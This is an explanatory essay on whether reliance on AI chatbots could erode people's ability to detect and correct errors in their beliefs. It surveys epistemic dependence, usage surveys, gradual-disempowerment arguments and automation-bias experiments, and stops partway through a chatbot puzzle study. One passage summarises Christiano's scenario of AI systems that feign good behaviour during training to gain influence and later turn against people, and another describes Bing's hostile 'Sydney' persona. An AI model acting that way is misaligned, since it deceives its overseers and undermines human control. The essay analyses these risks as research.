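# Could AI come to control how humanity understands the world, and how should a merger of humans and AI be judged?

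## What would it mean for AI to control how humanity understands the world?

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images or other content on request. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022, runs on one, and so do its competitors. People use chatbots to write letters and computer code, and to answer questions such as whether to see a doctor about a rash or where a candidate stands on taxes. Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their links, so someone who has never opened a chatbot may still read a model's account of a subject before any other.

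Philosophers, computer scientists and at least one former statesman have worried that people could come to rely on machines so much that they can no longer form or correct their beliefs without machines. Some would respond to this danger by merging human and artificial thinking so closely that the two could not easily be separated. Sceptics point out that people have always learned most of what they know from others. A useful definition of "control" must therefore exclude ordinary reliance on other people.

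### Depending on experts

Epistemic dependence means believing something on the word of a source whose grounds one cannot fully check. The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) opens with a list of his own such beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He has no evidence for either. He could perhaps gather evidence for any one belief on the list, but life is too short to do so for all of them.

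Hardwig argues that such beliefs are rational when a layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for the claim, for instance because the layperson knows that the expert has done the necessary research. This holds even if the layperson lacks the expert's evidence, could not collect it, and would not understand it. In Hardwig's view, someone who insisted on judging everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so where expert opinion exists, the rational layperson should usually not make up their own mind.

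Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article came about. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things "vicariously" or the community knows them but no single member does. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, by Almassi, accepts that experts rely on each other this way but rejects Hardwig's claim that one person's reasons for trusting another are not evidence for what the other claims. The dispute matters little here, since both philosophers treat dependence as a normal part of knowing things.

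On its own, the argument even favours deferring to AI. If a model answered medical questions more accurately than the local doctor, and B had good reason to think so, Hardwig's reasoning would recommend the model. Any danger must therefore lie in the conditions around the dependence, several of which Hardwig mentions in passing. A patient can ask other physicians about a cardiologist, and so rely on more than one expert. Biased or dishonest experts may fool laypeople, but among peers "they will be found out", because peers can test an argument that a layperson can only accept. And every chain of people trusting people has to end with someone who has the evidence. Relying on experts was tolerable because there were many of them, they had reason to expose each other's errors, and some people could check the evidence.

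### What changes when a few models answer

If the physician and the cardiologist both put the patient's question to the same model, the second opinion just repeats the first, and the patient can't tell. Rival chatbots restore some of the competition, provided they make different mistakes. The end of the chain also becomes harder to find. Some of the people whose writing a model learns from had the evidence, but the model's answer may not lead back to them. If experts then rely on models, and new models learn from what those experts write, part of the chain may run in a circle.

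People who could check an AI's output may also stop doing so. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or the absence of a warning from it, without enough scrutiny. Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task to an outside aid. Deskilling is losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. None of these is disastrous by itself, and most people don't regret leaving long division to a calculator, but each removes some of the checking that made dependence safe.

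A handful of companies supply the answers people get from AI, though the size of ChatGPT's lead depends on whether one counts time or users. When ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI claimed that people spent four times as long on it as on all other AI apps combined. That would be 80% of the total, but OpenAI was describing its own lead. The gap is smaller when counting users. ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026), a Portuguese report on a multi-country survey, says 34% of respondents use ChatGPT weekly, 24% Google's Gemini, 11% Microsoft's Copilot and 7% Anthropic's Claude.

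A model can also let people check claims they previously couldn't. A patient in a town with one doctor can now ask a model about advice they doubt. In a 45-market survey for the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a third of those who use chatbots for news said they ask them how reliable a news source is. The trouble starts when the model replaces the other sources, because people then have nothing to check it against.

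### A working definition, and a town to try it on

A source controls a group's understanding when it shapes most of what the group believes and the group can no longer detect or correct the source's errors by other means. A bestselling encyclopedia may shape many beliefs, but it does not have this control because its readers can consult another. A sealed military archive does not have it either, since hardly anyone's beliefs come from it, even though it may be impossible to check. For an AI, "other means" are independent checks, or ways of testing its answers that do not rely on that AI or on one that shares its errors.

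In a hypothetical town, doctors, teachers and journalists all consult the same model. It gives the wrong answer that older patients can safely combine a common heart drug with a certain painkiller, and a doctor who consults it prescribes both. The pharmacist has a doubt, but checks with the same model and fills the prescription. The newspaper's health column prints the same advice, and a teacher repeats it in class. A patient who asks around hears the same answer everywhere and takes the agreement as confirmation.

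Whether the model controls this town's understanding depends on facts the story has left out. Perhaps the pharmacist owns a handbook that no model wrote, and still opens it. Perhaps the doctor notices that several patients are bleeding and can work out why. In either case the town has an independent check, and the error will probably come to light. The distance to control then falls into four stages:

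- Occasional use. The townspeople put a question to the model now and then, and most of what they believe comes from elsewhere.
- Routine mediation. The model is where they look first, but handbooks, rival newspapers and experienced colleagues are still there, and people know how to use them.
- Dependence without an independent check. In some field, say medicine, nobody in town can test the model's answers any more except by asking it, or a similar model, again.
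- Control. The same holds for most of what the town believes, and errors stand because nobody can find or mend them.

A town may pass through these stages at different speeds for different subjects. People have a fair chance of discovering the drug error, because patients fall ill. A wrong account of why the town's mill closed fifty years ago, or of what people in the next country want, makes nobody ill. The town would probably lose the most independent checks, and notice the loss least, in history, politics and distant events.

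A town with an excellent model may well hold more true beliefs than its neighbours, and as long as the model stays excellent, the town seems to lose nothing by being unable to catch its rare errors. But the townspeople would have no way of telling whether the model was still excellent after the company's next update. The definition therefore depends on whether people can find errors, regardless of how many there are today.

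It also leaves open who does the controlling. The town's drug error could have arisen in three ways. The model may have picked up a mistake from old web pages, which everyone then repeated, so the town's beliefs drifted without anybody wanting them to. The model's owner, or a government with power over the owner, may have arranged for answers that favour a certain painkiller. Or the model may be an AI system with aims of its own, which the answer serves. Nobody has to be in control, because a group can lose the power to correct its beliefs without anyone gaining that power. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, on which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step, describes this kind of loss. A town can sue an owner or vote out a government, but it has nobody to sue if its beliefs drifted, and an AI system with its own aims might work against the correction.

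### An old worry

The fear that a new aid to thought will leave people worse at thinking is at least as old as Plato. In his dialogue *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers the invention of writing to King Thamus. Thamus objects that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memory and will seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a text only gets the same words back.

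Sceptics about AI worries like this story because writing plainly helped knowledge more than it harmed it, and we know of the complaint because Plato wrote it down. But the comparison with AI is limited, because writing made more independent checks possible. Two readers could compare the same page, and rival authors could attack it in print. A chatbot can answer questions, which removes Socrates' second complaint, but it writes a new answer for each reader, so there is often no shared text to compare. Thamus's point about unused abilities largely applies to AI as well.

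In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* he argued that computers ought not to make certain decisions even if they can. He also described large programs, built by many people over many years, that institutions kept relying on even though no living person understood them. Relying on such programs is already close to dependence without an independent check, and it doesn't require the machine to be intelligent.

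Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State, extended the worry to whole civilisations. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, published in The Atlantic, Kissinger (2018) describes hearing a conference talk about a program that plays Go and wondering how machines that gain knowledge by their own processes would affect history. He asks whether humanity might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture that was incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring to them. He also argues that algorithms fit patterns to data without explaining the reality that produced the data, so the world could become more transparent and more mysterious at the same time. Hui (2019), in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, restates his thesis as technology rooted in Enlightenment thought overtaking the philosophy behind it, and notes that Kissinger wanted a new philosophy in response. Kissinger's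 essay relies on analogy and questions, and offers no test of whether the Enlightenment was in fact ending. He returned to the theme in *Genesis*, a later book with two co-authors that also discusses the merging of humans with AI.

### How many people learn about the world through AI

By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 1.2 billion, roughly one person in seven worldwide, in the autumn of 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). OpenAI gave the latter figure at DevDay, its annual conference for developers, according to Denar.mk's *„ChatGPT“ го користат повеќе од 1,2 милијарди луѓе неделно*, and repeated it at a press briefing on 2 December, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The count includes people who only wanted a picture or a line of code,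 so surveys are a better guide to what people learn from AI.

The most useful of these comes from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. Its yearly survey allows comparison over time in six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US). The 2026 round took place in August and September. The figures below are shares of all respondents and come from *El uso de la IA para acceder a las noticias está creciendo* (ECO and Santamato, 2026) and *Generative AI and news report 2025* (Reuters Institute, 2025).

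| Use of generative AI | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use, weekly | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Any use, daily | 7% | 16% | 28% |
| To get information, weekly | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| To get news, weekly | 3% | 6% | 9% |

News is still a small part of this. In the separate, much wider survey behind *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, Reuters Institute researchers found that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call AI their main source. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, gets a higher figure because it asks about the past month. Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026) reports that 21% of UK adults, and 37% of those aged 25 to 34, had used AI for news in that time. Ofcom also noted that much of what those people read still originates with established broadcasters, according to LBC's *Ofcom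 report reveals one in five Britons uses AI* (2026).

Health questions are more common. In the United States, 32% of adults had asked a chatbot for health information within the past year, according to *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the health policy research organisation KFF. Shortly before the November midterm elections, only 8% of US adults said they were using chatbots for election information, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Of that 8%, seven in ten wanted to check things they had heard elsewhere, and four in ten, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

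About half of US adults had never used a chatbot as of February 2026, and two thirds of those non-users thought it unlikely that they would start within a year, according to Pew Research Center's *Why Don’t Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026). Many of them may still read AI-written answers in search engines. ECO reports that 57% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's autumn survey had come across AI in a search engine in the past week, and *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults read Google's AI Overviews. People don't seem to need much trust in AI to read its answers. Felix Simon, a Reuters Institute researcher, thinks ease of use draws people to AI for information more than trust does, according to *Türkiye'de haber için yapay zeka sohbet robotu kullananların oranı yüzde 14'e çıktı* (2026).

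On these numbers, most people are still at occasional use, and a fast-growing minority is somewhere in routine mediation. The surveys do not measure whether people could check an answer if they had to, which is what separates routine mediation from the later stages. The closest measure is a Reuters Institute question, asked in 27 markets, about following links to the original story. Only 4% of all respondents said they always or often do so from a chatbot, compared with 19% from a search engine. That gap mostly reflects how few people get news from chatbots (9% in those markets), and roughly four in ten of those users say they always or often click through. Those who do click are also more likely than search users to say they want to verify what they have read. These answers are self-reported and come from an unusually engaged group of early users.

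## How could everyday reliance end in a loss of control?

The town that consults one model for everything is imaginary, and the surveys put most real people at occasional use. Several authors have described parts of the route from one to the other. Joined together, the parts make an argument with six premises:

1. AI advice is good enough that following it usually makes sense.
2. Because the advice is usually right, people stop checking it.
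3. People who no longer check lose the ability to do so, and newcomers never acquire it.
4. AI systems write and select a growing share of what people read, so the material people might have checked against comes from AI too.
5. Errors then go uncorrected, and so do any aims of the AI systems that people don't share.
6. Each of these losses makes the others worse, so the process doesn't stop by itself.

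If all six hold for most of what a group believes, the group has lost control of its understanding in the sense defined earlier.

The argument requires all six premises to hold, so someone who gave each an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it, would give the whole argument only about 26%. But it can also hold for a single field, such as medicine, even if it fails for every other field.

### Why the argument starts from good advice

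Only a good model could get far along this route, because people soon drop an adviser that keeps failing them. As Hardwig's reasoning implies, most people may be sensible to stop checking a reliable model themselves. The danger arises when those who used to check on everyone else's behalf reason the same way. If the pharmacist in the imaginary town still consults the handbook, the argument fails for drugs, however little the rest of the town checks. Premise 2 is therefore mostly about pharmacists, editors, teachers and scientific referees.

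*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the term "belief offloading" for what happens when people stop checking. People offload a belief when they endorse a claim primarily because an AI system endorsed it, or keep believing it because the system keeps affirming it. Some offloading is harmless. Little else changes when a person asks a chatbot which shop to visit, but a person who asks what caused a war may rearrange many other beliefs around the answer. People also differ in how much thinking they hand over, and some go through the AI's reasons and comparisons before they accept its conclusion. The argument that everyday reliance could end in a loss of control depends on people offloading consequential beliefs without going through the reasons. The next section looks at experiments on how often people catch wrong advice.

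The decay of skills in premise 3 would make the change hard to reverse. If the townspeople could still check but didn't bother, one scandal might send them back to their handbooks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) presents randomised trials as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, and notes that there had been little evidence of how such slow risks affect individuals. Such trials can show what happens to a person, but a society may keep a skill alive in a few specialists after most people have lost it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) adds that an AI agent could weaken its user's curiosity by solving problems before the user has put them into words. Someone who never notices a gap in their knowledge has no reason to check anything.

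Premise 4 is about what people read. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI-generated text accumulating through many small decisions that each seem rational, until people can no longer verify it all. A newspaper saves money by publishing an AI-written column, and one column does little harm. But if most newspapers do it, comparing two of them may no longer provide an independent check. AI can also influence what people read by selecting it. A personal assistant that always finds the quickest answer may never show its user an article that contradicts that answer.

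The closest published counterpart to the whole argument comes from Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, a paper with 30 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They identify three mechanisms by which AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs:

- Persuasion and manipulation, which people may use deliberately for political or commercial ends, but which can also happen unintentionally, as when a chatbot flatters its user.
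- Cognitive offloading, which they think AI enables in a qualitatively different way from earlier technologies.
- Feedback loops between humans and AI systems, or among AI systems, which narrow the range of ideas that both draw on.

Offloading corresponds to premises 2 and 3, and feedback loops to premises 4 and 6. Persuasion fits less neatly because the six premises mostly describe neglect, in which people stop checking and errors accumulate. A sufficiently persuasive system might mislead people who are still checking, so premise 5 could hold without any loss of skill.

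Yang and colleagues think that the three mechanisms probably amplify one another, and that the loops already make ideas more alike and might later lead to fragmentation. Both outcomes would make it harder to check beliefs, because a uniform society has nobody left to dispute a shared error and a fragmented one has no common way to settle its constant disagreements. Yang and colleagues also believe AI could be an unprecedented means of improving how people reason, though they don't expect this to happen by default.

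### Ideas that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known account of the slow route. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, but more because these systems can't run without people. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has reasons to keep them educated and fairly content. If AI did the work instead, those reasons would weaken, even if no AI system rebelled.

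Their chapter on culture applies this to beliefs, values, practices and art. It borrows from evolutionary theory, treating ideas as variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, as recipes and currencies do. Others exploit psychological weaknesses, as a parasite exploits its host. But all of them have needed human minds to survive, which has limited the damage. A sect that forbade eating would soon die out because its members would starve. Less extreme harmful ideas were selected against more slowly, because communities that adopted them tended to lose out to others. Kulveit and colleagues call this protection imperfect and acknowledge that ideologies have driven people to murder, suicide and genocide.

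The printing press and the video camera changed how ideas spread, but a person still had to write the book and another had to want to read it. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is the first technology that could gradually replace human thinking in every role it plays in culture. Once AI systems create ideas, pass them on and select which ones survive, an idea may spread because it is easy for machines to process and transmit. It could keep spreading even while it harmed people, because its survival would no longer depend on theirs.

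This argument about harm is plausible, but it depends heavily on what happens outside culture. AI systems currently run on electricity and hardware that people pay for, so an ideology that ruined those customers would eventually ruin the AI systems too. This limit disappears fully only if AI also does most of the economy's work. Kulveit and colleagues think it might, but a reader who doubts their economic chapter has reason to doubt the worst outcomes in the cultural one.

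The need for human hosts also never did much to protect truth. People have always been able to keep harmless falsehoods going, such as a wrong story about why the town's mill closed. Critics, schools and rival accounts did more to correct them. Kulveit and colleagues list education and critical discourse among the ways people deliberately guide their culture, and what premises 2 to 4 describe threatens both directly.

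People would have ordinary reasons to let AI into their culture. AI systems can offer patience and affection that are scarce among humans, along with cheap tutoring and therapy. As more of public life passes through AI, people who avoid it are at a growing disadvantage, and some parts of culture may eventually be as hard to take part in without an AI as a court case is without a lawyer. Societies do learn to handle the hazards of new media, as they slowly did with email spam and online radicalisation. Kulveit and colleagues call these defences "cultural antibodies" and worry that AI will produce new hazards faster than people can develop them. That worry would remain even if ideas still spread according to human tastes, because AI systems that test huge numbers of messages could find the most gripping conspiracy theory much sooner than human propagandists would.

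Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a personality that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted in early 2023. It called itself by that name and was volatile, defensive and occasionally hostile. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the material entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, readily behaved like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the pattern survived partly because machines reproduce it easily.

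Sydney is decent evidence that AI output can return through human culture into later AI systems, as premise 4 requires, but weak evidence for premise 5. People spread the story because they found it entertaining or alarming, so it still depended on people to spread. Companies also noticed the behaviour and now usually modify their public models to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm was small. A hostile chatbot is also much easier to notice than a slightly slanted account of history.

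### Two degrees of disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably and human culture may flourish, but people have a smaller share of influence. They compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to produce remarkable work but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them. In this scenario, people get most of their news, analysis and entertainment from AI systems, which still make it for human audiences. Kulveit and colleagues say this is not obviously bad in itself, but it would leave people less able to steer their culture away from harmful ideas.

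Absolute disempowerment is worse. In the economic version, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy that no longer serves them. In the cultural version, people may become irrelevant to a culture they can't follow, or AI systems may use them as a resource in ideological battles whose stakes they barely understand.

AI could come to control how people understand the world well before that. People who are comfortable and well entertained might already be unable to detect or correct most errors in their beliefs, and their comfort would give them little reason to find out.

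### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) traces the problem to how people train and judge AI. Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many messages and keep whichever works, because votes are easy to count. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because there is no quick way to measure success. Machine learning is very good at tasks where success is easy to measure. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty and increasing their knowledge, and between persuading someone and helping them find out what is true.

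This is a reason to doubt premise 1. A reassured patient may rate an answer highly even if it was wrong. If a company relied mainly on such ratings to improve its model, the advice could stop being good but still seem good, and Hardwig's reasons for deferring would rest on a measurement that was no longer reliable. Doctors who track recoveries have a better measurement, but there is no equivalent for most political or historical questions.

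Christiano, who calls this scenario "going out with a whimper", expects people to notice many of these gaps and patch them for a while. Eventually the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning and has to be done by trial and error, again guided by something measurable. Investors end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have influence, and laws appear to solve problems while making them harder to see. People do get richer for a time, so thoughtful observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a clear moment when most people agree that something is.

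The second half of his essay concerns AI systems with aims of their own. Training searches through many possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would have reason to score well in order to gain more of it, so training might keep it along with systems that just do their job. Testing for good behaviour could then reward systems that only seem well behaved. Christiano doesn't know how often such systems would appear. If they did, they would probably make themselves useful at first and turn against people only when people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Premise 5 covers this case as well as plain error.

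*What failure looks like* describes what happens if researchers fail at intent alignment, which roughly means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. In the discussion below it, Christiano says that in his median outcome people solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues are less reassured by such a solution. In their scenario, the economy, culture and state drift away from what people want even if every AI system does what its operator asks, because companies and governments keep asking for things that reduce human influence.

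Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano, doubts that the slow middle stage would last. He expects people with fairly well aligned AI to use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo manipulation such as social media feeds that maximise clicks, but if they can no longer do that, he expects them to lose nearly everything soon after. Christiano concedes that the period might be brief in calendar time but thinks it contains the last chances to act. Shulman is right that a good model could help expose a bad one, provided their errors differ. But people have to suspect manipulation before they try to undo it, and in Christiano's scenario they struggle to agree that it is happening.

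### Many small harms and one shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes an accumulative path to AI catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. Most discussions of AI catastrophe focus instead on one decisive event. The harm from climate change builds up in a similar way, since no single emission matters much.

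She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Personal AI assistants are everywhere, and each successful manipulation leaves its victim more vulnerable to the next. Convincing fakes have damaged public debate and spread into private life, so people can't be sure that a message from a friend is genuine. The harms spread from one system to another, just as the failure of one power station can bring down a grid.

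People lose independent checks in this scenario too, but for a different reason than in premise 2. The townspeople stopped checking because they trusted their model, whereas Kasirzadeh's citizens might check eagerly and still fail because they can no longer tell genuine documents from synthetic ones. Some may distrust everything, which leaves them no better informed than those who trust too much. In her account, the damaged information system also helps make society fragile enough to collapse, but the six premises could all hold in a society that never collapses and whose shops stay full. Her thought experiment shows how the harms could combine, but not how likely that is.

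### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in these scenarios are far too passive. He argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, uses only positive feedback, which reinforces a change, and leaves out negative feedback, which dampens it, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He considers this a form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society adapts to it.

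Jedlička describes several processes that could keep everyday reliance on AI from ending in a loss of control. People respond to what they think AI means as well as to what it does, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can break a healthy bank. They also organise to resist or regulate technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The United States, the European Union and China have different laws and institutions, so they are unlikely to adopt AI in the same way. People who feel that someone is taking away a freedom often try to restore it, which psychologists call reactance. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI is enough on its own to set off reactions that redirect its development. Warning people about disempowerment might therefore help to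 prevent it.

Jedlička's charge is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she describes citizens resisting surveillance. Christiano, whom Jedlička doesn't single out, expects populist movements and even some states to hold back on AI. Still, in all these scenarios resistance fails or makes matters worse. Kasirzadeh's citizens end up under more surveillance, and Christiano's cautious states fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička is right that these outcomes need an argument, because resistance sometimes works.

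Writing before Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues addressed the question of why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. Part of their answer is competition. A company that keeps humans in charge of decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and a state that refuses AI may lose power to its rivals. They also argue that pressure spreads from one part of society to another. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect human jobs. Even a successful defence can move the problem elsewhere. If a government protects citizens from harmful AI content by deciding what they may read, it gains power over how they understand the world.

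The competition argument is strong for armies and trading firms but weaker for beliefs. A doctor who verifies every answer may see fewer patients than one who doesn't, but a law requiring all doctors to verify would remove that disadvantage within the country. People don't lose business by reading a history book, but newspapers compete on cost, so competition puts more pressure on writers than on readers. The point about spreading pressure is more convincing, because it explains how an industry could weaken the law that would have protected careful doctors.

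Jedlička's critique does not challenge the quality of AI advice (premise 1). Its effect on whether people check that advice (premise 2) is uncertain. Reactance should make people more suspicious when they feel pushed, but asking a chatbot because it is quick doesn't feel like losing a freedom. Jedlička also expects some people to become attached to AI companions and defend them politically, which would make them less suspicious. Protest alone does little to prevent the loss of skills (premise 3), because skills can decay without anyone agreeing to it. A profession that insisted on examinations without AI might do more.

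The critique is a stronger objection to the premise that AI will write and select much of what people read. Strikes, laws and customers who prefer human work can all limit this, and if the limits differ between countries, people would still have some outside sources to compare against. Whether errors then go uncorrected depends on what AI's opponents know. The workers who broke the looms could see them, but a large and angry movement against AI could still be unable to say which of its members' beliefs about distant events were false, because people can distrust a source without knowing which of its claims are wrong.

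Premise 6 is the most open to objection, because a process can reinforce itself and still level off. If each loss of checking causes another half as large, the total settles at twice the original loss, but if each causes another that is 10% larger, the total grows until no checking remains. Resistance lowers the ratio of each loss to the one before it, and competition raises it. Neither side of this dispute estimates that ratio, although later sections describe formal models of how knowledge might shrink. Jedlička's list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, which makes early choices hard to undo and would help the loss last.

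Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them. He warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves just because they often have in the past. If people's skills decayed during that time, those who finally turned against the machines might have to relearn how to check a claim before they could stop relying on them.

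## Do people notice when AI advice is wrong?

Premise 2 of the argument that everyday reliance could end in a loss of control is that people stop checking advice that is usually right. Researchers have tested this since the 1990s by slipping deliberate errors into a machine's advice and counting how many people catch them. Participants have included students in flight simulators, doctors, and recently members of the public solving puzzles with a chatbot. People miss many errors in these experiments, including some they would probably have avoided without help. They also reject a fair amount of good advice, which complicates the remedy of telling everyone to be more sceptical.

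### Errors in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Its failures could lead to two kinds of error:

- In an error of omission, the user misses a problem because the computer didn't report it.
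- In an error of commission, the user follows a wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it.

In the imaginary town, the doctor makes an error of commission by prescribing two dangerous drugs because the model labels them safe. If a pharmacist misses the danger because no warning appeared on the screen, that is an error of omission.

Among 80 student volunteers, the half who flew with the computer had far lower response rates than those who had only the flight instruments, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). General carelessness can't explain the omissions, because both groups faced exactly the same events. *Automation*, a report from the same research programme, makes this comparison and also notes that the computer modestly improved performance whenever it worked properly. Whether such an aid helps overall therefore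 depends on how often it fails. The comparison was with having no aid, so a human co-pilot who had promised to watch the gauges might have caused the same lapses.

Researchers had usually studied automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and explained them with a single model based on attention. The review found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, people who trust a machine direct their limited attention elsewhere. This is often reasonable, and a busy doctor has more reason to do it than a student in a laboratory experiment.

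### Doctors with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o alongside conventional sources. The 22 doctors in the control group got unaltered recommendations, while the other 22 got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research.

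Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), participants earned points on each case for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, for listing findings that supported or opposed them, for their final diagnosis and for sensible next steps.

The control group averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%, a difference of 11.6 points. Qazi and colleagues report a larger loss of 14.0 points because they adjusted the difference using a statistical model. Such models usually allow for chance differences between the groups, for instance in the doctors' experience. If the doctors who received the errors happened to be slightly stronger, subtracting the averages would understate the harm. Chance differences of this size are unsurprising with 22 doctors per group,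 and both figures lie within the 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points. For the final diagnosis alone, the averages of 90.5% and 76.1% differ by 14.4 points, and the adjusted loss is again larger, at 18.3 points.

These figures average over all six cases, but the AI advice contained errors in only three. If those errors did no harm on the other three cases, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether doctors do worse with flawed AI advice than with none.

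Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A mistaken note from a senior colleague might have misled the doctors just as much, and no group in the trial received the same errors from a person or a textbook. So the trial does not establish a special weakness for machines. It does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect these doctors, and the objection leaves that untouched. A colleague's mistake also tends to stay within one hospital, whereas a popular model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of them. (In a later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, researchers tested whether a nudge could reduce the problem.)

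Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A product that was wrong this often would probably not stay in use for long, so the experiment mostly shows how people behave before they have learned to distrust a system.

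The best counter-evidence comes from a trial in a real clinic, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. Researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. When they tried to tell which notes came from doctors with the chatbot and which from doctors without it, they did hardly better than chance. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that the doctors would have caught errors, because if the chatbot and the doctor mostly agreed, the notes would look alike whether or not the doctor had checked anything.

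### Surrendering to a chatbot

Unlike doctors, most people who use chatbots are not trained to question a diagnosis. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested a broader group of 1,372 people in three main experiments and a small online replication. They used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

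Participants could ask a chatbot built on GPT-4o about each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short and confident explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

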